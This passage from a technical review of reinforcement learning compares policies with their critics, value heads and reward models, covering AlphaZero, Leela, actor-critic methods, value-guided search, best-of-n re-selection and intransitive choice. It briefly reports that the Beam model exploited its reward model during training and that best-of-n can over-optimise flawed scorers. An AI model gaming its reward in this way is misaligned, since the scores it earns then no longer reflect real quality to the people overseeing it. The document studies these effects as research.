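where the sum covers every legal move b. The misalignment score is the KL divergence from π_v to the search's distribution, KL(π ‖ π_v), averaged over positions. The score uses the search's visits rather than the policy head's own probabilities, so both sides of the comparison depend on the value head.

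The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, leaves the loss unchanged but changes the training data in two ways. During self-play, it sometimes picks a move from π_v instead of from the search. For each stored position, it also stores the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version whose predicted value differs most from the original's.

VISA-VIS cut the average misalignment score by about half across all tic-tac-toe positions. On a 4×4 board the score fell 76%, from 1.41 to 0.327, and in Connect Four it fell 56%, from 0.975 to 0.425.

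The two larger games have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues searched for difficult ones. They made AlphaZero play its least favoured move throughout 100,000 games and kept the endgame positions where AlphaZero's squared value error was above 1. This gave 10,241 positions on the 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. Three separately trained networks had misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors were not specific to one network. The selection still favours VISA-VIS, because it excludes positions that AlphaZero evaluated well and VISA-VIS evaluated badly. The scores are also weak evidence of how either performs on positions that arise in normal play.

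### Testing the misalignment score

The misalignment score can be high even when the search and the value head rank the moves identically. Values lie between −1 and 1, so π_v can make one move at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another, but a search may devote nearly all its visits to one move. The table shows the score for a position with seven legal moves when the search puts all its probability on one of them.

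| Value head's predictions | Does it prefer another move? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen move wins, six others lose | No | 0.59 |
| Chosen move wins, six others draw | No | 1.17 |
| All seven moves are equally good | No | 1.95 |
| Chosen move draws, one other wins, five lose | Yes | 1.72 |
| Chosen move loses, six others win | Yes | 3.81 |

Choosing arbitrarily among seven equal moves scores worse than missing a win. Grupen and colleagues report averages of 0.975 and 1.41 for AlphaZero, both within the range that complete agreement can produce.

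Endgame positions have fewer legal moves, which makes agreement look better. With three legal moves, the first three rows of the table would be 0.24, 0.55 and 1.10, so an average of 1.41 would have to include real conflicts. Such conflicts are likely in any case on the 4×4 board, where the value head's average squared error on the selected positions was 2.63.

One comparison in the tic-tac-toe experiment supports this doubt about the score. Grupen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero on games that started from random positions, so it saw every position many times. It made no confident value errors, yet its misalignment score was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values and aligned values are different things. But the formula also gives a high score to a decisive search paired with accurate values, so the result may reflect the formula more than the network.

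In the paper's most striking examples, the value head predicts a loss for the current position. The score instead uses the value head's predictions for the positions after each move. A value head could underestimate the current position and still rank the next ones correctly.

The improvement in the value head's accuracy does not depend on this formula. VISA-VIS reduced the average squared error on tic-tac-toe positions outside the usual course of training from 1.44 to 0.64. A simpler measure of misalignment would be the share of positions in which the value head rates another move above the one AlphaZero chose.

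### Leela Chess Zero

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) makes a comparison of this simpler kind using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. The study mostly used the engine's policy head without search, which solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles.

They also collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which one of the network's intermediate layers favoured the right move but the final output did not. In 97.0% of them, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's move, so the two heads ranked these moves in opposite orders. The puzzles were selected because the policy failed, so this figure does not estimate how often the two heads conflict in chess generally.

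No such conflict existed before the move, when the value head gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, even though a winning move was available. After the winning move, the average rose to 75.6%.

The two numbers are consistent because the value head predicts results under the kind of play it was trained on. The policy gave the right move an average probability of 16.9%. Multiplying this by the winning chance after that move gives about 13 percentage points, and the other moves add about 10 more. The total, 23%, is close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. A low value in a winnable position can therefore be an accurate forecast for a player who usually misses the win. In the tic-tac-toe examples, by contrast, AlphaZero found the winning move and the forecast of a loss was wrong.

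Leela's training target did not cause the missed moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search used in training, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the right move, but they probably never did.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the policy chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity of one late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This suggests that the policy's preference for safe moves, which works well in ordinary positions, carried over to positions where it was wrong. The full engine can recover the right move with enough search, because the value head rates the resulting position highly.

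A developer could prevent conflicts between the policy and the estimated value of each action by using one output for both, but this seems to make a system weaker. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in 9×9 Go, a network with a single head for both performed substantially worse than one with separate heads.

### Actors that stop at a local peak

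A simulated robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint, so a program cannot score every possible action and take the best. Methods such as TD3 instead train an actor network to output a good action. At each update, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's Q-value, and adjust the actor to move its output that way. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) notes that the same gradient is used to train soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method whose policy is a probability distribution and whose objective also rewards randomness.

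In TD3, unlike in CoinRun or AlphaZero, maximising the critic's score is the actor's whole training objective. Any difference between the actor's choice and the critic's favourite action is therefore a failure to reach that objective. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, measure this failure in state s by the actor's shortfall,

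max Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ(s)),

where μ(s) is the action the actor chooses and the maximum is over all actions a. The shortfall is zero if the actor has found the best action, and it can never be negative.

The gradient contains information only about actions very close to the current one. At the top of a small peak, every slight change lowers Q and the gradient is zero, so the actor stays there even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere. Training a large neural network rarely gets stuck in this way, because the network has so many weights that some direction usually leads to improvement. But an action may have only one or a few dimensions, and the task determines where the peaks are.

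Jain and colleagues created tasks with many separate peaks by restricting the actions available in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Only actions inside randomly placed spheres worked normally. Any other action had no effect on a hopping or walking robot, and if the task was a pendulum on a cart, it pushed the cart to the left.

The paper's method, SAVO, uses several actors in sequence. The first proposes an action a₀ in the usual way. The second trains on max(Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀)), which raises the value of every action worse than a₀ to Q(s, a₀), so only peaks higher than that remain. A third actor does the same with the better of the first two proposals, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest Q. Because the flattened regions have no gradient to follow, SAVO also trains networks to learn smooth approximations of these functions.

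Jain and colleagues prove that no step increases the number of local peaks. They also state that the method converges to the optimal policy in a simplified setting, but they prove only that it converges to a policy that its own updates cannot improve, which may still be at a local peak.

SAVO performed better overall than a single TD3 actor and several alternatives on seven tasks, each run with ten random seeds. The tasks included the restricted robots and systems that recommend items from a list of thousands. In one MuJoCo comparison, adding actors raised the average return from 1,108 to 3,517 and roughly doubled the time needed to choose an action. SAVO also helped TD3 learn faster on tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. On the standard MuJoCo tasks, a single actor did as well as SAVO.

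One experiment tested whether the actor or the critic was at fault by training a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removing two of them. Performance fell significantly even though the critic was unchanged. This suggests that one actor can fail to find good actions even when a nearly optimal critic scores them. The test does not fully separate the two explanations, because the critic had learned to predict rewards for the three actors together, and the remaining actor may have led the robot into states that the three seldom visited.

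### A one-state failure of soft actor-critic

A simpler example removes these complications. Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, designed a task with a single state, in which the agent picks one number a between −1 and 1, receives a reward and finishes. The reward is

5 − 100(a − 0.1)² if a ≥ −0.6, and 0 otherwise.

The best action is 0.1, which earns 5. To the left of it, the reward falls to −44 at a = −0.6, then jumps to 0 and stays there. After 20,000 steps, SAC's critic matched this function very closely, but its policy had settled on the flat section, where every action earns 0, about 5 points less than the best action.

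Early in training, SAC's policy is spread over a wide range of actions, many of them far from the peak. Suppose it sampled actions uniformly from an interval of width 1.5. Its average reward would be about −12 with the interval centred on the best action, but about −5 with the interval against the left edge, because more of the actions would land on the flat section. A broad policy therefore improves by moving left, away from the best action.

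SAC then narrows the policy to a set level of randomness, equal to that of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37. A policy of that width centred on 0.1 would earn about 3.9 on average, so moving back would now be an improvement. But the policy would have to pass through the actions near −0.6, which score −40 or worse, and its updates move it away from them.

SAC's objective rewards randomness, which, like the KL penalty in RLHF, can make even a perfectly trained policy give some probability to actions that its scorer ranks lower. Perrin-Gilbert checked whether this explained the result by running SAC with the centre of its policy fixed at 0. The actor's loss, which counts both the Q-values and the randomness, was much lower than in ordinary SAC. The original policy had therefore not minimised its own loss, so the randomness in the objective does not explain the result.

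The flat section is an extreme case of the low reward variance that slows training in RLHF.

Perrin-Gilbert's algorithm, AFU-beta, avoids this trap. It trains a separate estimate of where the best action lies, using actions whose Q-values are unusually high, and removes the part of the actor's gradient that points away from that estimate. It found the best action in the one-state task, but on seven standard MuJoCo tasks it did not differ significantly from a version without the correction, possibly because such traps are rare there. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) drops the actor and uses Q-functions designed so that a program can find their maximum directly.

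### Telling the causes apart

The experiments differ in where the conflict appears and in whether the policy or the scorer was right.

| System | Where the conflict appeared | Main cause | Which was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Levels unlike the training levels | Policy and critic generalised differently | Neither |
| AlphaZero, tic-tac-toe | Mostly rare or unseen positions | Separate losses and too little data on those positions | The policy, in the published examples |
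| Leela, forgotten puzzles | Unusual tactical positions | The policy's habits carried over badly | The value head |
| SAC, one-state task | The only state in training | The actor's search stopped at a worse action | The critic |

Training a policy and its critic with separate losses allows them to disagree, but does not explain where they do. PPO also uses separate losses, yet the policy and critic favoured the same direction on ordinary CoinRun levels. In tic-tac-toe, the value head's errors were concentrated on positions with few training examples.

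A developer can distinguish poor generalisation from failed search by checking states that were common in training. If the conflict disappears there, more varied data should help. If it remains and the critic ranks the actions correctly, as in the one-state task, more data of the same kind will not help, because the actor cannot reach the best action. Resetting the network weights may not help either. Jain and colleagues did this periodically with a TD3 agent in a maze game with a complicated Q-function, and none of the reset versions did better than ordinary TD3.

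The last column matters if a developer wants to let the scorer overrule the policy. Choosing moves by the value head's one-step predictions would fix nearly all of Leela's forgotten puzzles if the only options were the right move and the policy's move. Choosing by the critic would also fix the one-state task, but in CoinRun it would leave the agent at the wall without the coin.

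## Re-selecting a policy's outputs with its own scorer

A developer can draw several outputs from a trained policy and use the policy's own scorer to pick one. This would change nothing if the policy always produced the output its scorer rates highest. In practice it usually raises the score, though much of the rise has an ordinary explanation.

### What sampling alone predicts

In best-of-n, the scorer rates n complete outputs and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. Lambert notes that this does not change the model. The "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on an answer, often rely on related techniques.

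If the scores of a policy's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of n independent answers scores above the mean, on average, by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n.

| Answers drawn | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |

The gain of 1.77 standard deviations for best-of-16 is the same for every policy with normally distributed scores, including one trained to earn low scores. A gain therefore shows that the policy does not maximise the score, but this is true of any policy that samples varied answers, so it is not evidence that the policy has some other goal.

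The size of the standard deviation is more informative. If a policy nearly always writes its top-scoring answer, the standard deviation is close to zero and best-of-16 adds almost no points. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that best-of-n gives worse results at large n after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. One would expect this if training makes a policy's answers more alike, since extra samples then add little.

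Re-selection can raise the average score even of a policy that is optimal under the KL penalty. In the earlier worked example at β = 0.5, the best policy has an average score of 1.11. Best-of-16 returns response A 98.7% of the time and raises the average to 1.99. But the penalty also rises, so the net value, which is the measure used in training, falls from 0.77 to 0.09.

### Tree search with a value head

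Developers who train with PPO usually keep the policy and discard the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept both and combined them in a tree search like AlphaZero's. Their method, PPO-MCTS, repeats four steps up to 50 times to choose each token.

1. Starting from the text so far, it follows a branch of possible tokens. It favours tokens with a high estimated value, a high probability under the policy and few earlier visits.
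2. At the end of the branch, it adds the policy's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. It runs the critic on the partial text to estimate the reward still to come.
4. It averages this estimate into the values of the tokens that led there, after allowing for the KL penalty.

The method then chooses a token by visit counts, as AlphaZero does with moves.

In the main test, GPT-2 Large had to continue negative text positively, or positive text negatively. PPO trained the model for 100 steps, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy's most probable next word was "bad", which led to a negative ending. The search selected "person" instead, which led to a positive ending.

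The search raised the success rate compared with sampling from the same policy, from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive text and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative text. Liu and colleagues tried more alternatives on the positive task. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method, positive task | Success rate | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
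| Sampling from the policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, picked by the value head | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, picked by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value head picks each token, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model as critic | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value head | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| Sampling after 900 more PPO steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |

About 12 of the 34 points came from removing randomness. When the tree held only the policy's most probable token at each step, the critic's estimates could not affect the text, but the success rate was still 64.1%. The outputs for each prompt were almost identical in this setting, while the full search kept nearly as much variety as ordinary sampling.

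Choosing the best of 50 samples with the value head brought no improvement, probably because the value head was scoring finished texts. PPO trains it to predict reward from partial texts, and Liu and colleagues note that nothing in training makes its output on a complete text match the reward. Choosing with the reward model, which is trained to score complete texts, raised success to 72.2%. If the same classifier both picked and graded the outputs, all 50 samples failed in the remaining 28% of cases. Tree search could do better because it reached continuations that the policy rarely samples.

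Longer training closed nearly all of the gap in success rate but made the text somewhat less fluent. The policy after 100 steps was therefore still far from what PPO could achieve, and further training would also have gained much of the reward that the search did. Combining the two also worked, with search on a policy trained for 400 extra steps succeeding 96.2% of the time.

Human judges confirmed the improvement in sentiment. On the positive task, they found the searched text more positive than the sampled text in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%, and the results on the negative task were similar. But the search reduced relevance, which the classifier did not score. Judges more often found the sampled text on topic, by 44% to 37% on the positive task and 50% to 30% on the negative one.

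The gain was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter chat assistant trained on HH-RLHF. Search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the searched reply only 50.9% of the time. In the human evaluation, the searched replies had a win rate 5 points higher than the ordinary policy's.

### Good forecasts and poor rankings

Mathematics is a harder test for a critic because a wrong step can look much like a right one. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained two language models with PPO on school and competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and counting the correct answers.

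By the usual measure, the critics were well trained. Explained variance is

1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean),

so a perfect critic scores 1 and a critic that always predicts the mean scores 0. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked how often the critic gave the highest value to the truly best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the critic stayed near 20% for most of training and improved only slightly.

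Both results can hold because explained variance is measured across partial solutions to many different problems. Suppose the chance of success has a variance of 0.09 between problems, because some are harder than others, and a variance of 0.01 between the next steps available at any one point. A critic that predicts each problem's difficulty exactly but can't distinguish between steps makes errors with a variance of 0.01 out of a total of 0.10. Its explained variance is 0.9, yet it picks the best of five steps no more often than chance.

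Real solutions seem to resemble this example, since most steps in the measurements barely changed the policy's chance of success. PPO's training data also contain little direct evidence about alternatives. Every partial text within one response gets the same target, the final reward, and the policy seldom continues the same partial solution in two ways. The critic's errors grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises common openings and cannot generalise to the more varied text that follows.

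VinePPO, which replaces the critic with nine sampled continuations from each point, identified the best step far more reliably than the critic did. Many of the steps therefore differed enough for a good estimate to tell them apart. VinePPO also trained better policies than PPO on both datasets.

Two studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses in newer models. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) held the policy fixed, trained critics until they stopped improving, and used them to pick the best of several continuations. They compared a standard critic, which outputs a number directly, with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

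| Continuations | Chance | Standard critic | Generative critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic beat chance by 8 to 14 points, which is better than VinePPO's result. Its task may have been easier, since a critic in ordinary PPO has to follow a policy that keeps changing. Its average error was about the same from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network can do in one pass. Estimating whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working out much of the rest. The argument relies on a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, and it concerns hard cases that may not resemble school mathematics.

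GPT-5, used as a critic without training, had more than twice the squared error of the trained generative critic, even after the researchers told it the policy's size and average success rate. A strong mathematician can similarly misjudge the value of a partial solution by overestimating or underestimating the writer's ability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured whether a critic's estimate moves in the same direction as the true chance of success as a solution proceeds. In one solution, the policy wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation. The true chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4. The share of changes with the correct sign was 50.3% at the start of a full PPO run and 45.9% at the end. Many true changes are small, so noise in the estimates pulls this share towards 50%. But in a separate test with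 a fixed policy, the standard critic's share was 51.2% even after the noisier cases were filtered out.

PPO can still train a policy with such a critic. In the common setting where each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate, every update uses the actual reward, so a poor estimate adds noise but does not change which behaviour the updates favour on average. Picking between two next steps by their values depends entirely on the critic, so its errors can change the choice.

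### Why search helped and ranking failed

The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they appear to. In the sentiment experiment, the value head was also weak without search. Letting it choose each token succeeded 62.5% of the time, slightly less than always taking the policy's most probable token, and produced the least fluent text of the methods compared. On the chat task, the same method cut the average reward from 1.718 to 0.895, so the policy's token choices were better than the critic's even by the reward model's own scores. However, the method sampled from the critic's ranking and ignored the policy's probabilities among the top tokens, so randomness may explain part of the drop.

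Tree search can work with a less accurate critic because it averages many estimates, looks several tokens ahead and still favours tokens to which the policy assigns high probability. Small advantages in single comparisons can then add up over a whole text.

The tasks were also very different. The sentiment texts had at most 20 tokens, and a single word can make one positive or negative. A mathematical solution could run to 1,024 tokens, and its result may depend on an error that only shows up several steps later. It is unclear which difference matters most, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how well their critic ranked alternatives, and Kazemnejad and colleagues did not use theirs to guide a search.

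### Re-selecting with the reward model

Best-of-n with a reward model avoids having to score unfinished text, but its usefulness depends on how well the scores track quality. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the policy and the number of draws, although training a policy with the same model can work poorly. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so small differences between them don't affect which output it selects.

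Real reward models make mistakes. Suppose that score and true quality are both normally distributed across a policy's answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. Best-of-16 then raises the score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations, but raises quality by only 1.77ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the gain in quality is 0.88 standard deviations, at zero re-selection is no better than picking an answer at random, and below zero it lowers quality. A correlation measured on text from other sources may not carry over to a trained policy, which has already learned to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lu and colleagues' annotators, for example, often disagreed with the best reward model about trained policies' answers.

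In this simple model, more draws never hurt as long as ρ is positive, but in practice they can, because the highest scores may come from unusual answers on which the reward model is badly wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) cites several studies that observed this over-optimisation with best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that developers can add best-of-n to models trained with PPO or DPO, and that a larger n may increase the risk by making these errors easier to find.

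Few recent studies re-select a finished policy's outputs with the reward model that trained it. The closest is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then used it as the reward model to train a proof-writing model with GRPO. The proof-writing model also learned to grade its own proofs, and part of its reward was for matching the verifier's grade.

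The finished writer attempted each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad 32 times, revising its proofs, and then selected the proof it graded highest for each problem. The verifier rated the selected proofs significantly higher than the average of the 32. As the sampling baseline predicts, the policy therefore did not maximise its scorer's rating. The test is circular as a measure of quality because the writer had learned to grade from the verifier.

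For full competitions, Shao and colleagues used a larger search, starting with 64 proofs of each problem. They had the model check each proof 64 times, revised the highest-scoring proofs and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the top-scoring results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The selected proofs were therefore good by the experts' standards, but the contribution of re-selection is unknown because the experts did not grade the rejected proofs and the search rewrote proofs as well as selecting them.

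### When the lower-scored answer is better

On problems with a checkable answer, selection by a scorer can be compared with a vote among the policy's own answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Taking the most common final answer gave an average accuracy of 70.2% over seven benchmarks. Taking the solution rated highest by a process reward model, which scores individual steps, gave between 68.1% and 69.5% across four 7-billion-parameter models, and 70.7% with a 72-billion-parameter model.

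The smaller scorers therefore did more harm than good, on average, when they overruled the majority. The majority's lead was largest on a set of science and engineering questions, where it was right 84.9% of the time and the smaller scorers' picks were right 71.8% to 78.4% of the time. The results depend on the subject and the policy. With a smaller version of Qwen, most of the listed scorers matched or beat the majority on Chinese benchmarks. Nothing indicates that any of these scorers was used to train the policy, so the comparison is better evidence about reward models in general than about a policy and its own scorer.

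According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam was trained with GRPO, and its main reward came from another language model that compared each of its answers with a fixed reference answer. In the first version of the recipe, Beam's rating on a separate in-house comparison rose early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. After that peak, Beam's answers got worse as it followed the reward model more closely, so using the same model to re-select among them would probably have made the problem worse.

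Beam's developers also found that the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so they subtracted a length penalty. Under the final recipe, the rating rose throughout training. The in-house comparison predicted a 56.5% win rate for Beam against another model, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. These results are evidence of the final policy's quality, but they do not test whether picking Beam's highest-scored answers would improve quality further.

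### Value networks in current training

Value-guided search requires a critic, and many recent language models are trained without one. Shan and colleagues write that PPO-style methods have "fallen out of favor" because accurate critics are difficult and expensive to train. Developers often use GRPO or the similar RLOO instead. DeepSeekMath-V2 and Beam both use GRPO, so their developers could re-select outputs with a reward model but have no value head to guide a search.

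Memory is part of the reason. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic takes another 112 gigabytes during training, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues. PPO also tended to fail on long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces this to a badly initialised critic and a reward signal that fades over long texts, and fixes much of the problem by training the critic on the initial policy before PPO starts.

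The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO and VAPO as methods that keep the critic. Comparisons on mathematics suggest that a standard critic makes little difference, but an improved one can help. Shan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B-Base but used different data and benchmarks.

| Study | GRPO, no critic | PPO variant with a standard critic | New critic |
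| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shan and colleagues | 50.2% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

The generative critic in the first row roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. The critic in the second row adds up a small change for each token instead of estimating every partial text afresh. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against about 50.5% for standard critics. That small improvement probably does not explain an eight-point gain by itself. Wang and colleagues also found that the critic's value estimates were more accurate overall.

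Other work changes the critic's form. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains it to classify the expected reward into ranges instead of predicting one number. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) drops the separate critic network and estimates value from the policy's internal states with a small added component. This method beat PPO on average with two different models. All of these projects use the critic to train the policy, and none uses it to change the finished policy's outputs. Liu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter assistant therefore remain the most direct evidence on what a language model's value head can add after PPO.

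## Why a transitive scorer need not yield a transitive chooser

Best-of-n always keeps the answer with the highest score, so its choices from a fixed set of answers cannot form a cycle. A policy trained on the same scores may still choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even if training worked perfectly.

### When choices must be transitive

A menu is the set of options offered to a chooser on one occasion. Suppose every option has a fixed score s, no two scores are equal, and the chooser always takes the highest-scoring option on the menu.

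1. If it takes A from the menu {A, B}, then s(A) > s(B).
2. If it takes B from {B, C}, then s(B) > s(C).
3. It follows that s(A) > s(C), so the chooser must take A from {A, C}.

The proof works only if each option has the same score on every menu and the chooser always takes the highest-scoring option. Ties don't cause cycles if the chooser breaks them by a fixed order, such as alphabetical. If it instead takes whichever tied option is listed first, its choices among three options with equal scores can form a cycle.

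Best-of-n comes close to meeting these conditions. If a developer stores ten answers to one prompt and a reward model scores each separately, the choices from different subsets of the ten will be consistent with each other. A game-playing program that always takes the move with the highest Q-value is also transitive over the moves in a single position, as long as its critic stays fixed.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that turning separate scores into pairwise verdicts might introduce new cycles. By the proof above, this can happen only if the judge gives the same answer different scores or breaks ties inconsistently.

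### Disagreement without a cycle

For a single prompt, a policy's likelihoods are numbers, so they rank the outputs transitively, just as a reward model's scores do. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, while the policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The two orders differ on every pair, but the policy's order, C then B then A, has no cycle. The ranking errors measured in released models are differences of this kind, so they are not evidence of intransitivity.

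Random sampling can make a consistent policy look inconsistent. Among samples that are either A or B, the share that are A is π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's probabilities as the strengths. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 9%, 6% and 4%, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. Someone who recorded one result for each pair would see a cycle 22% of the time.

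Researchers usually test choice probabilities instead of single choices. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three versions of stochastic transitivity, all of which apply when A beats B, and B beats C, at least half the time.

| Version | How often A must beat C | If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as the smaller of the other two figures | At least 60% |
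| Strong | At least as often as the larger of the other two figures | At least 80% |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that weak stochastic transitivity is equivalent to transitivity of the majority choice. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so a policy's samples for one prompt do too. A real cycle therefore requires several menus, and for a language model each menu is usually a separate prompt.

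### Options inside the prompt

When a user asks a language model which of two plans is better, the plans are part of the prompt and the response is a label such as "1" or "2". Replacing one of the plans creates a new prompt. The policy's label probabilities for the old prompt don't logically constrain its label probabilities for the new one.

The same applies to the reward model. Picking A from {A, B} and picking A from {C, A} are different inputs to it, and Bradley-Terry training could produce these scores:

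| Menu | Scores | Higher-scoring pick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, B} | A 1, B 0 | A |
| {B, C} | B 1, C 0 | B |
| {C, A} | C 1, A 0 | C |

Numerical scores guarantee a transitive ranking only within each prompt. Across the three prompts, the reward model's rankings form a cycle, and the choices of a policy that earned the maximum reward on every prompt would form the same cycle.

The loss allows this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, it depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Training therefore does not fix A's score on one menu relative to its score on another. The loss also fits the gap between the two picks separately for each menu, so the three gaps need not be consistent. If the raters were consistent, a network that generalises well would probably learn consistent gaps, but because of the data and the network, not the loss.

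*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt, and proposes having annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would put their scores on a common scale. A could still score differently on two menus if the annotators judged picking it from one menu differently from picking it from the other.

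Reward models can also respond to how the options are laid out. Fein and colleagues found that strong reward models show position bias when a text lists the answer options. They warn that RLHF could pass this bias on to policies.

Some scorers can produce cycles even among responses to one prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes general preference models, which give one score to each pair of responses. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, but A can still beat B, B beat C and C beat A. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent this cycle. If each pair were compared equally often and each of these wins occurred two thirds of the time, the best-fitting scores for the three responses would be equal.

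### Taking the first option listed

The simplest cyclic chooser ignores the content and takes whichever option comes first. Given the lists (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. If the last list is (A, C) instead, it chooses A and appears transitive. If each list is ordered at random, it produces a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as a chooser that flips a coin.

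This chooser breaks the condition that an option keeps the same score on every menu, because the score depends on the option's position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly requires that an option's utility not depend on the label it appears under.

Some language models come close to this extreme. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models, mostly older ones, chose between two texts. They chose the first text 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the run.

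*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimated position bias separately from preference for 20 models. On professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two equally attractive tasks by 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no position bias. The bias was generally weaker in models that reason before answering.

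### Three lines of reasoning

A cycle can also come from combining transitive orders. This can happen when a model follows one of three equally likely lines of reasoning each time it answers, and each line leads to a different ranking of the options.

| Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

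Over many trials the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with lines of reasoning in place of voters. The choice probabilities violate even weak stochastic transitivity, but a user would see no inconsistency in a conversation that followed a single line of reasoning.

Training on a consistent scorer may not remove such a cycle. Suppose the reference model has the probabilities above, so it favours one option by 2 to 1 on every menu. Suppose also that the reward model gives each option the same score on every menu, with A highest and C lowest. By the formula for the best policy, training divides the odds of C over A by exp((r(A) − r(C)) / β). The policy therefore still favours C over A unless r(A) − r(C) is at least β · ln 2, which is 0.07 points at β = 0.1 and 0.35 points at β = 0.5. Training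 also strengthens the preferences for A over B and B over C, so the whole cycle remains if the difference is smaller than that.

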